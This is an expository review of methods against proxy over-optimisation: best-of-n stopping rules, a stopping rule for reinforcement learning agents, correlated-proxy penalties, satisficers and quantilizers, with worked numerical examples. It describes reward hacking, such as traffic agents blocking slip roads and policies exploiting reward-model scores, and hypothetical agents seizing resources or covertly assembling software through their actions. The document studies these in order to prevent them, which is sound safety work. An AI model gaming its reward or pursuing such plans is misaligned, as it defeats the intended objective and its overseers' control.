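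The test of the rule covered 2,878 combinations of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem, each with 10,000 sampled answers. The table gives accuracy for four reward models with a limit of 8,192 answers. "Declining" refers to the cases where ordinary best-of-n eventually gets worse.

| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, with rule | Declining cases, 32 answers | Declining cases, no stopping | Declining cases, with rule | Answers saved |
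|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama RM-RB2 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule reduced the number of answers sampled by a fifth to a third, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Where accuracy declined with more sampling, the rule recovered less than half of what had been lost since 32 answers. Capping every question at 32 would have avoided those losses, but overall accuracy with the smallest Skywork model would have been 32.6% instead of 37.3%, because most questions benefited from more sampling. A good rule has to distinguish the questions that benefit from more sampling from those that get worse, and this one does so only partly.

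Estimation error is one likely reason. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, suppose someone labelled 32 answers and found 16 right and 16 wrong. The difference between the two measured standard deviations would have a standard error of about 0.3. The sample could not reliably distinguish a difference of 0.4, which gives a crossover of 23, from one of 0.2, which gives a crossover of 268,000. Without labels, the estimate is worse. The program also repeats the test as answers arrive, which gives it many chances to stop by accident.

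The formula can make the crossover look closer than it is when wrong answers' scores are skewed towards low values, because a long lower tail increases the standard deviation without helping any wrong answer to win. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores of wrong answers from Llama-3-8B had a larger variance than those of correct answers under all six reward models tested, but they were skewed in this way.

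### When the higher-scoring group is wrong

The rule also fails if wrong answers have the higher mean, which happened in 11% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined. The outcome then depends on which group has the larger spread.

If wrong answers have both the higher mean and the larger spread, accuracy declines from the start. The fitted model labels the wrong answers as right, so the group it labels right has the larger spread. The second condition for stopping therefore never holds, and sampling continues while accuracy falls.

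If right answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, accuracy falls at first but would recover with enough sampling, and the rule may end the search before it does. This combination occurred in only 1.4% of cases. Yano and colleagues suggest allowing early stopping only when the two means differ by at least 1 point. That cuts the share of such cases to 0.4%, but it also cuts the share in which stopping could help from 71% to 57%. The 71% and 57% figures overstate the benefit, since a larger spread among wrong answers may not reduce accuracy within any practical number of samples.

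These percentages come from labelled answers, but the rule has to identify the groups without labels. A mixture model will find two groups even if correctness is not what separates them. If nearly every answer to a hard question is wrong, the two groups may both consist mainly of wrong answers, in which case the crossover between them gives no information about accuracy.

### Stopping when another answer costs too much

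Even when sampling enough answers would make the selected one almost certain to be right, accuracy may improve slowly. The error rate shrinks exponentially as n grows if the checker is perfect, but only roughly as a power of n if scores are normally distributed. For example, if right and wrong answers have the same mean score and the scores of right answers have a 20% larger spread, sampling ten times as many answers cuts the error rate by a factor of only two or three. The compute needed for sampling can therefore justify stopping long before any turning point.

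Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer as one of Weitzman's closed boxes, with the proxy score as the prize and computation as the fee. If every answer costs c and has a random score v, the threshold τ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v-\tau,\,0)] = c.$$

The rule is to keep sampling until an answer scores at least τ, and then return that answer. The threshold τ is the score at which the average improvement from another answer equals its cost.

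In practice, the distribution of scores is unknown and differs between prompts. Kalayci and colleagues estimate its upper tail from the answers sampled so far, and set τ optimistically so that early estimates do not end the search too soon. They also convert each score to an estimated chance that a user would accept the answer. An answer at or above the prompt's estimated 99th percentile counts as certain to be accepted, and one that scores one point below that has a 54% chance.

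In tests on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, the adaptive method needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than a fixed n to reach the same acceptance rate, for target rates of 75% or more. When both methods used the same number of answers on average, the adaptive one found the higher-scoring answer in more than 54% of comparisons for most cost settings. It saves computation by stopping early on easy prompts and sampling more answers only for hard ones.

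All of these results use the proxy score, and the rule assumes a higher score means a better answer. The example with r(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰ shows what can go wrong. If the score is the percentile, the threshold is τ = 1 − √(2c), and the returned answer is a random draw from the answers that score above it.

| Cost per answer | Threshold percentile | Average answers sampled | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
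| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.782 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.738 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.578 |

As computation gets cheaper, the rule requires a higher score before sampling stops, and the true reward falls. Kalayci and colleagues limit this effect by giving no extra credit for scores above the 99th percentile, but in this example the true reward has already fallen a long way at that percentile.

Yano and colleagues compared the share of correct answers under the two stopping rules when both drew the same number of samples on average. With 32 answers per question, the rules did almost equally well, at about 32%. With 1,024 answers, Yano's rule reached 33.9%, while the versions of Kalayci's rule with a target acceptance rate peaked at 128 answers and then fell to about 32%. The comparison at 1,024 answers is somewhat unfair, because Kalayci's rule is designed to save computation and its benchmark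 is roughly what best-of-100 would achieve.

The table also shows that a threshold can work well if it is not set too high. Accepting the first answer above the 80th percentile gives a true reward of 0.782 with five answers on average, while the best fixed n gives 0.746 with eight. A developer with a calibration sample could choose the threshold that gives the highest true reward and not raise it further, however little compute sampling takes.

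## Stopping a learning agent when only the proxy's error is bounded

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stopping rule that needs no true scores, whereas finding the best number of answers to sample usually requires them for at least some answers. The rule's user must supply an upper limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. If that limit is correct, training ends before the true reward starts to fall.

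### Policies as points in a shape

The rule applies to tasks that can be modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of several states and picks an action. The state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the average total reward it earns, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1.

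To turn a policy into a point, count how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later steps in the same way. This list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure, η. Suppose a task has one state, two actions and a γ of 0.9. The discounted number of steps is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. An agent that picks the first action 70% of the time has the occupancy measure (7, 3). If the actions earn 2 points and 1 point, its return is 7 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 17. In general,

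$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, whatever the reward. The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents, such as a cube. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. With 100 states and five actions, the polytope has up to 400 dimensions.

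In this space, a reward is the direction in which returns rise fastest. Some parts of a reward don't affect how policies compare. For example, adding a point to every step raises all returns equally. Karwowski and colleagues remove these parts from both the proxy and the true reward, then measure the angle between the results. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

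### How the path turns

Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip each morning and one each afternoon, and can take a fast or a slow route. Let x be the share of mornings on which it takes the fast route, and y the share of afternoons. Every policy is then a point in a square with sides of length 1. The fast route saves two minutes in the morning and one in the afternoon. The proxy counts the minutes saved, so its direction is (2, 1). The true reward is (1, −0.5), where the afternoon value is negative because the fast route then passes a school as the children leave.

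Training starts at (0.2, 0.1) and uses steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it can move exactly in the proxy's direction, and it reaches (1, 0.5). The robot now takes the fast route every morning, so x cannot rise further. The path then goes up the side of the square to (1, 1).

| Policy | Proxy | True reward, if (1, −0.5) | True reward, if (1, 1) |
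|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Turn (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| End (1, 1) | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

With the school taken into account, the true reward rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.5, peaking where the path turns. The proxy overvalues afternoon speed from the start, but before the turn the gain from faster mornings outweighs the harm. After the turn there are no morning gains left, so further optimisation only increases afternoon speed, which lowers the true reward. Noise and extreme errors play no part in the fall.

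The same thing can happen in a polytope with hundreds of dimensions. As long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But each time the path hits a face of the polytope, it is deflected, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that along a path of steepest ascent, the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases. Later stretches point further from the proxy's direction, so more optimisation makes a fall in the true reward more likely.

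### The stopping rule

Let α be the angle between the next step and the proxy, and let θ be the largest angle that the user thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. The true reward is then at most α + θ from the step. If α + θ is below 90°, every plausible reward rises. If it is above 90°, at least one plausible reward falls, so training should stop. The condition for stopping is the same as cos α < sin θ. Since cos α is the proxy gain per unit of distance, divided by the size of the proxy, the rule is to stop at the first policy π_i for which

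$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert.$$

Here R₁ is the proxy, and M removes the parts of it that do not affect how policies compare. The pseudocode reverses the inequality, both in the paper and in its conference version, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024). In the robot example, that code would stop training before the first step.

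The angle between (2, 1) and (1, −0.5) is about 53°, and its sine is 0.8. On the first stretch the path runs parallel to the proxy, so the gain per unit of distance equals the size of the proxy, and the ratio is 1. On the second stretch the ratio is 0.447, which is below 0.8, so the rule stops training at (1, 0.5), where the true reward peaks.

Suppose there is no school and the true reward is (1, 1). This reward is only 18° from the proxy, well within the limit of 53°, so the rule stops at the same place. The robot then earns 1.5 when it could have earned 2. A user who knew the angle was only 18° could have avoided this loss, because the sine of 18° is about 0.32 and the path would have continued to the end.

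### Planning for the worst case

Both true rewards in the example are plausible under the 53° limit. The rule stops the agent because one of them would fall, regardless of how likely each is. If every direction within 53° of the proxy were equally likely, continuing past the turn would raise the true reward three times out of four. The average of those directions is the proxy's direction, so an optimiser that maximised the average, as Armstrong's robot does, would continue to (1, 1). Stopping is justified only if we can't defend such odds, or if a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

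The rule guarantees that no reward within the limit falls before training stops. Karwowski and colleagues also claim that it picks the policy on the path with the best worst case, which is true in the square but not in every polytope. In a cube with sides of length 1, with a proxy of (2, 2, 1), a starting point of (0.5, 0.25, 0.5) and a limit of 30°, the rule stops at (1, 1, 0.875). Among plausible rewards the same size as the proxy, the smallest improvement over the start is 2.210 there and 2.223 at the end of the path, (1, 1, 1). At least one plausible reward falls between these two points, but it had already gained more than others, and the one that had gained least still rises.

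They also give a formula for finding the best worst case among all policies, including those off the path. Its value increases with movement along the proxy and decreases with movement at right angles to it. For the robot, the answer is again (1, 0.5).

The paper's upper bound on the regret from stopping is weaker. For rewards of size 1, the regret is at most the widest distance across the polytope minus cos θ times the distance travelled. In the square, this bound is about 0.88, while the actual regret under the school reward is 0.22.

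### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial tasks whose true rewards they knew. The tasks included grids that an agent must cross, some with a cliff to avoid, tasks shaped like branching trees, and tasks with random connections between states. For each task they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They trained agents with two methods that add randomness to the agent's choices, and raised the optimisation pressure by reducing that randomness.

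In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. The rule prevented the fall in every case. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers made the proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often the fall happens with rewards that people design. Proxies further from the true reward produced larger falls and earlier peaks. Agents that gave more weight to the future also had slightly larger falls, while the number of states made no clear difference.

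Preventing these falls meant losing a lot of true reward compared with optimising the proxy fully. The table gives the loss, averaged over the two training methods.

| Task | Average loss | Median loss | A quarter of runs lost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Trees | 21% | 9% | 37% |
| Grids | 30% | 21% | 50% |
| Grids with a safe path | 41% | 37% | 69% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 43% | 72% |

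A loss is unsurprising when four cases in five had no fall in true reward to prevent. But stopping often caused a loss even in the cases with a fall, because most falls were small. On a line fitted to these cases, the average loss from stopping was about 39% when the fall was tiny and zero when the fall was about a fifth of the whole range of true reward. Stopping produced a gain on average only when the fall was larger than that. Individual cases varied widely around the line, which explains less than a quarter of the variation, and a few gained more than 60% from stopping.

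The researchers knew both rewards, so they could give the rule the exact angle. A user with only a cautious upper limit on it would stop earlier and usually lose more. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method when avoiding a fall is essential, which fits the results. If a moderate fall is tolerable, these experiments favour training to the end.

### Whether the rule stops too early to be useful

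One reader of the work predicted that the rule would stop training too early to be useful, and gave the example of a program learning to play Super Mario. The proxy gives a point for every step to the right. At first, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits rises along with the proxy, then drops once Mario learns to jump. If the rule had to keep that reward from falling, training would have to end before Mario cleared the first obstacle.

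Another reader answered that the limit on the angle rules out rewards so unlike the proxy. A rough calculation, which leaves out the step that removes irrelevant parts of the rewards, supports this. Suppose a level has 100 squares, the proxy gives a point for reaching each one, and the pit reward gives a point only for the square with the pit. The cosine of the angle between them is 1/√100, or 0.1, so the angle is about 84°. A limit of 53° would exclude the pit reward.

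The objection still applies when the limit is loose. With a limit of 80°, the rule stops as soon as the path has turned more than 10° away from the proxy. In high-dimensional spaces two unrelated rewards are usually close to 90° apart, so a user who knows little about the proxy can't rule out large angles. The experiments also partly support the objection. On grids with a cliff, the rule typically lost more than 40% of the true reward even when given the exact angle, though on tasks with random connections it typically lost almost nothing.

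A deeper criticism is that the rule assumes the proxy is always roughly right, but the worst proxies fail completely in unfamiliar conditions, as the bounty on cobras did when people began breeding them.

One of the researchers replied that the angle gives roughly equal weight to all states and actions, including ones that nobody ordinarily reaches. By this measure the bounty was far from the true aim from the start, and an accurate limit on the angle would have stopped the scheme early. This answers the criticism in theory, but setting an accurate limit would have required someone to think of cobra farms in advance.

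### Knowing the angle

A limit that is too high makes the rule stop too soon and lose some reward, but the guarantee still holds. If the limit is too low, the rule may give no protection at all. In the robot example, any limit below 26.6° lets training run to (1, 1), even though the true reward is 53° away.

When a proxy is learned from data, Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from the learning method and the amount of data. If experts can judge the true reward with some effort, the user could also use their judgements to estimate the angle directly. The user could ask for these judgements when the rule first stops training, since a smaller limit would let training resume.

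The angle is worth estimating because it belongs to a family of distances between rewards that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define in *STARC*. They prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret when an agent optimises one reward in place of the other. Any other distance with both properties differs from theirs only by bounded factors.

Measuring the distance from samples is harder. Skalse and colleagues tried it on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target, comparing the original reward with a version that changes the rewards of individual steps but ranks policies the same way. The true distance was 0, but their estimate was about 0.9. For rewards scaled to length 1, that corresponds to an angle of about 53°, so a user of the stopping rule would have treated a perfect proxy as if it were as bad as the one in the delivery example.

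Skalse and colleagues think the cause is that their method adds up absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The estimates still ranked four altered rewards correctly, from equivalent to opposite. This is enough to choose between proxies, but the stopping rule depends on the size of the angle.

The method also needs the occupancy measure at every step. Running the policy many times gives an estimate, but this is slow and noisy. Even in their small tasks, Karwowski and colleagues could not follow the path of steepest ascent exactly, so they approximated it with their two training methods.

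### Measuring the error on familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people choose proxies. A designer imagines ordinary behaviour and chooses a measure that correlates with success under it. In one of the paper's tasks, a few self-driving cars help regulate motorway traffic. The true reward is shorter journeys and the proxy is average speed, which is a reasonable guide to journey time when people drive normally. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars behind the blockage never got on.

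They therefore measure the error as a correlation, r, between proxy and true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. This needs true rewards only for familiar behaviour. To guard against unfamiliar behaviour, they penalise distance from the base policy with the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\eta^{\pi}(s,a)}{\eta^{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

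Both occupancy measures are scaled here to sum to 1. The χ² divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL does. Suppose an agent spends half its time on something the base policy does 10% of the time. The χ² divergence is 1.8 and the KL divergence is 0.5. If the base policy does it only 1% of the time, χ² rises to 24 and KL to 1.6. For the earlier example of a language model that exploits heavy-tailed scores at a KL divergence of 0.15, χ² would be about 100,000.

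Let P be the improvement in the proxy over the base policy and G the improvement in the true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The right-hand side is positive when P/√χ² is greater than √(1 − r²). √χ² is a distance from the base policy, and if we treat r as the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine. The test is then the same as Karwowski's, except that it gives more weight to common behaviour and uses the total change from the base policy instead of the latest step. With r at 0.6 (again 53°), a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.21 at a χ² of 1.2, but guarantees no true gain at a χ² of 2.

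They train the agent on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², instead of stopping when the guarantee no longer holds. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
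| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time. With the penalty, the agent achieved about 85% of the possible improvement on traffic and insulin, but only 11% on pandemic restrictions, where the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. These figures are favourable because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each task. Someone without the true reward would have to rely on an estimate of r.

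The distance from the base policy has to cover the situations the agent reaches as well as its choices in each one. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised only changes in the choices, the insulin agent did no better than the base policy. Small reductions in each dose together led to dangerous glucose levels.

### Narrowing the set of plausible rewards

Karwowski and colleagues call for principled ways to relax their method that would lose less reward. One way is to keep the worst-case reasoning but allow fewer rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, first work out the exact worst case among all rewards with a given correlation:

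$$G_{\min} = rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

With the numbers above, the guaranteed gain rises slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24. The set of rewards is still very large and includes many that no person would want. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider a smaller set, containing only weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars in the traffic task. The weights are unknown but cannot be negative. A reward for blocking slip roads, for example, would be in this set only if someone had listed blocking them as a feature.

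Agents trained either way did better in the worst case than Laidlaw's, and their true rewards were competitive. The version with known features did best when the test rewards used the features it had been given. Its advantage shrank when the test rewards used features it had not seen in training, while the version without features still performed well.

Liu and colleagues also excluded from the worst-case results any run in which the agent did something the base policy never does. In such a run, the agent's reward could be arbitrarily bad, so the worst case has no limit. They reported separately how often this happened. More accurate estimates of the distance from the base policy made it rarer.

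The user still has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, which correspond to angles of about 73° and 26°.

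## Quantilizers, which sample from the top options and do not maximise

A searcher can decide in advance what score is good enough and stop at the first option that reaches it, without estimating how wrong the proxy might be. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. His 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, points out that a satisficer does not have to estimate the effort or benefit of further search. The target, which he called an aspiration level, tends to rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

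Simon's interest in such methods began in Milwaukee in the 1930s, with two officials who jointly ran the city's playgrounds. They agreed on the programme's objectives but kept arguing over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. One thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the other as a place where children could play together with adult guidance. The standard method in economics textbooks was to compare what an extra dollar spent on each would achieve, but nobody could measure that.

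*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than 60 years of research on satisficing and reports that it usually does worse than optimisation when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are not.

### What a target leaves open

When several options meet a target on the proxy, the target does not determine which one the search returns. Suppose a software agent has to make one paperclip, and pressing a button is enough. Seizing a factory and then pressing the button also meets the target. A satisficer takes the first plan it finds that meets the target, so its safety depends on the order of the search.

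A satisficer may even have a reason to turn itself into a maximiser. Suppose a game-show contestant wants to win at least 9 paperclips on average. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she would average 8.5 and miss her target. If she commits beforehand to taking as many as she can, she will average 9 and meet it.

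### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to fill this gap, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer chooses an option in four steps:

1. Start with a trusted reference distribution, such as how often competent people would choose each option.
2. Rank the options by their proxy scores.
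3. Keep the highest-ranked options that together make up a fraction q of the reference distribution.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

If P(a) is the reference probability of option a, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} P(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An option that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the reference distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to options the reference distribution can produce.

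No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If people would choose a harmful option once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 100. The same limit applies to average harm. Let c(a) be a hidden cost that the proxy leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{P(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a).$$

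The average hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times its average under the reference distribution. The proof assumes only that the cost is non-negative, so the bound holds even for harms nobody has thought of.

### Choosing q

Suppose a firm uses a quantilizer to choose trading plans, with its own traders' choices as the reference distribution. The proxy is profit.

| Plan | Share of traders' choices | Profit | Hidden cost |
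|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| Good | 9% | 30 | 0 |
| Excellent | 0.99% | 50 | 0 |
| Causes a market crash | 0.01% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The traders' average hidden cost is 1. The next table shows what happens as q falls.

| q | Chance of a crash | Average profit | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 12.3 | 1 | 11.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 14.6 | 2 | 12.6 |
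| 0.1 | 0.1% | 33.0 | 10 | 23.0 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 59.5 | 100 | −40.5 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |

The firm does not know which plans are harmful, but it may be able to estimate k, the average hidden cost of its traders' plans. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a guarantee that the average true value is at least the quantilizer's average score minus k/q.

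The firm can find the q with the best guarantee by starting with a small q and raising it as long as the next option's score is higher than the current guarantee. At q = 0.01 the guarantee is −40.5 and the next plans earn 30, so the firm should include them. At q = 0.1 the guarantee is 23.0 and the next plans earn only 10, so the firm should stop. The rule works because adding options to an average raises it only if they are better than the average, and the total hidden cost that the guarantee allows for stays at k however many options the firm keeps.

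The best choice of q can be very sensitive to k. If the firm estimated k at 3 instead of 1, the guarantee at q = 0.1 would be only about 3, and the best q would be 1, which means copying the traders. Rare disasters also make k hard to estimate, since a record of 1,000 past plans would probably contain no crash.

### In what sense the rule is optimal

Suppose the firm knows only that hidden costs are non-negative and average at most k under the reference distribution. If a strategy makes some option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under that distribution, all the hidden cost might come from that option, and the strategy's average cost would then exceed k/q. To keep the worst case within k/q, the firm must therefore keep each option's probability within 1/q times its reference probability. A quantilizer achieves the highest average score within that limit by giving the top-scoring options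 as much probability as the limit allows until the probabilities add up to 1.

The quantilizer picks at random so that no single option is too likely to be chosen. Even a moderate-looking rule, such as always taking the option at the 95th percentile, would give one option a probability of 1, and that option might carry all the hidden cost. Carey notes that the same problem affects methods that maximise a weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour, because they too can settle on one action.

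The cap on probabilities blocks the exploit that defeats a KL penalty when scores are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, the exploit raised the probability of some outputs from one in a billion to 1%, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it to at most one in 10 million.

The guarantee weakens if options can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose half of the traders' plans do hidden good worth 100 and the other half do hidden harm worth 100, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful plans earn more profit, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 samples only from the harmful plans. MIRI lists this as a weakness of quantilizers.

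Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference distribution has any guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising. For example, if no trading plan could do more than 20 points of hidden damage, the firm should take the plan that earns 1,000. So quantilizing makes sense when the proxy may overlook large harms but not large benefits.

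### Comparison with best-of-n

Best-of-n has a similar bound. An option can win only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its reference probability. The average hidden harm is therefore at most n times the reference average, so best-of-100 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* derives the same bound differently. It bounds a family of divergences for best-of-n, including one that measures the log of the largest factor by which any option's probability increases. The bound on that divergence is log n, which means that no option becomes more than n times as likely.

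For the same bound on hidden cost, the quantilizer scores higher on average than best-of-n. With q = 0.01, its choice averages the 99.5th percentile, while the winner of best-of-100 averages about the 99th and falls outside the top 1% in 37% of cases. Best-of-n would need 199 draws to match the quantilizer's average, which would nearly double the bound on hidden cost. The quantilizer has the higher KL divergence even though its bound is the same as that of best-of-100. Its divergence is 4.6, compared with at most 3.6 for best-of-100 by the formula that Beirami and colleagues analysed.

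A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, describes how to build one from a language model. The developer samples some answers, uses a reward model to estimate the score that marks the top fraction q, then keeps sampling until an answer passes that score. This last step takes 1/q draws on average, so the method needs about as much computation as best-of-n. The commenter considers best-of-n simpler and almost as good. A developer who has true scores for a calibration sample could use them to choose q, just as they could to choose n.

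### An unsafe or unhelpful reference distribution

A quantilizer's safety depends on the reference distribution. If the average harm under that distribution is large, a bound of 1/q times that harm gives no useful protection. The reference distribution also limits what the quantilizer can achieve. If only one human plan in a million would solve a problem, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably, and the hidden harm could then be a million times the human average. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well and where a modest improvement is valuable.

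People often suggest a language model trained on human writing as the reference distribution. In a 2021 note, Carey argues that such a model already acts as a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. If people would write a prompt one time in a billion, supplying it can make a harmful text that begins with it a billion times as likely. Selecting further among the answers multiplies the bound again.

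MIRI argues that a quantilizer would be unlikely to build a maximiser and delegate the task to it, because doing so would be bizarre under the reference distribution. This is a good answer to the problem with satisficers, but it depends on how the people whose behaviour forms that distribution work. If they were programmers who routinely hand their problems to optimisation software, delegating to a maximiser would not be bizarre.

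A clever system could also fill the top fraction with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. The bound protects against this if someone else has fixed the reference distribution, because the variations must share the plan's original probability. It doesn't protect against this if the system writes its own list of options and gives each an equal chance.

### Decisions that add up

The bound also weakens when an agent quantilizes one decision after another. With q = 1/8 for each of two decisions, some pairs of actions become 64 times as likely as under the reference distribution. Over 100 decisions with q = 0.01, the limit on this increase is a factor of 100^100, which is too large to be useful.

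If the total hidden harm is the sum of a separate harm from each decision, the original bound of 1/q still holds. Later work extended this case to tasks with many connected states, and showed that a computer can find the best policy about as easily as in ordinary optimisation. But the harm may come from the combination of decisions. Suppose a program buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference distribution does each half the time. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software. The trading program could spell out any software through choices that are each only twice as likely as under the reference distribution. Random trades would almost never spell out a given piece of software, but the bound for separate decisions does not rule out the trading program doing so.

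Quantilizing whole plans restores the guarantee but allows only a small improvement in the score. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of the scores of 100 independent decisions, and each decision's score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top 1% of whole plans average about 27 points above the mean. Quantilizing each decision separately at 1% would gain about 267 points but give almost no protection against harmful combinations.

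### A maximiser with a few bits of choice

One critic argues that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximiser with a very short output. A maximiser limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output, give or take a constant, can score about as well as a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of options. For the top 1% of options, log₂ 100 is about 6.6 bits. MIRI's researchers had already rejected limiting an AI system's output as a way to control it, so the critic considered quantilizers a failure.

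The comparison is useful, but it concerns the score that each can reach, whereas the harm depends on what the bits select. If a maximiser chooses from 100 plans drawn from the traders' distribution, the result is best-of-100, which obeys the bound. Singling out the market crash in the trading example would take log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. If the bits instead specify a computer program, a few of them might be enough to start something dangerous. The critic's argument therefore applies to a reference distribution of arbitrary programs, but is much weaker for one of ordinary human plans.

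### Discarding the very top

If the options with extreme scores are the suspicious ones, a quantilizer might do better without them. In the trading example, dropping the top 0.01% would remove every crash, and the rest of the top 1% would earn 50 points with no hidden cost. Discarding the top answers also helps in the earlier example, where the true reward of a language model's answers peaks at the 89th percentile and then falls. Answers from the top tenth have an average true reward of 0.74, compared with 0.83 for those between the 85th and 95th percentiles.

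Taylor's quantilizer keeps the top options because it assumes no knowledge of which plans have hidden harms. Without that knowledge, the plans between the 85th and 95th percentiles could be as harmful as the top tenth, so choosing from them would lower the score without improving the guarantee. Someone who knows how the errors are distributed needs neither the top options nor random choice. In the language-model example, always taking the answer at the 89th percentile gives 0.84. *AISC team report*, from an AI Safety Camp team, examines variations of this kind, and one researcher involved warned that small mistakes about the distributions of error and true value can greatly change the best percentile.

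Another variant chooses at random among options whose scores are within some margin of the best score. This avoids mediocre options when only a few are good, but it no longer limits how likely a rare option can become. In the trading example, any margin below 95% of the top score would leave the market crash as the only option.

### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, using records of people playing them. For each q, he kept the top fraction q of the recorded games by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared the results with imitating every recorded game and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the proxy.

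| Game | Proxy | True objective | Recorded games | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Finishing quickly | 901 | Somewhat worse |
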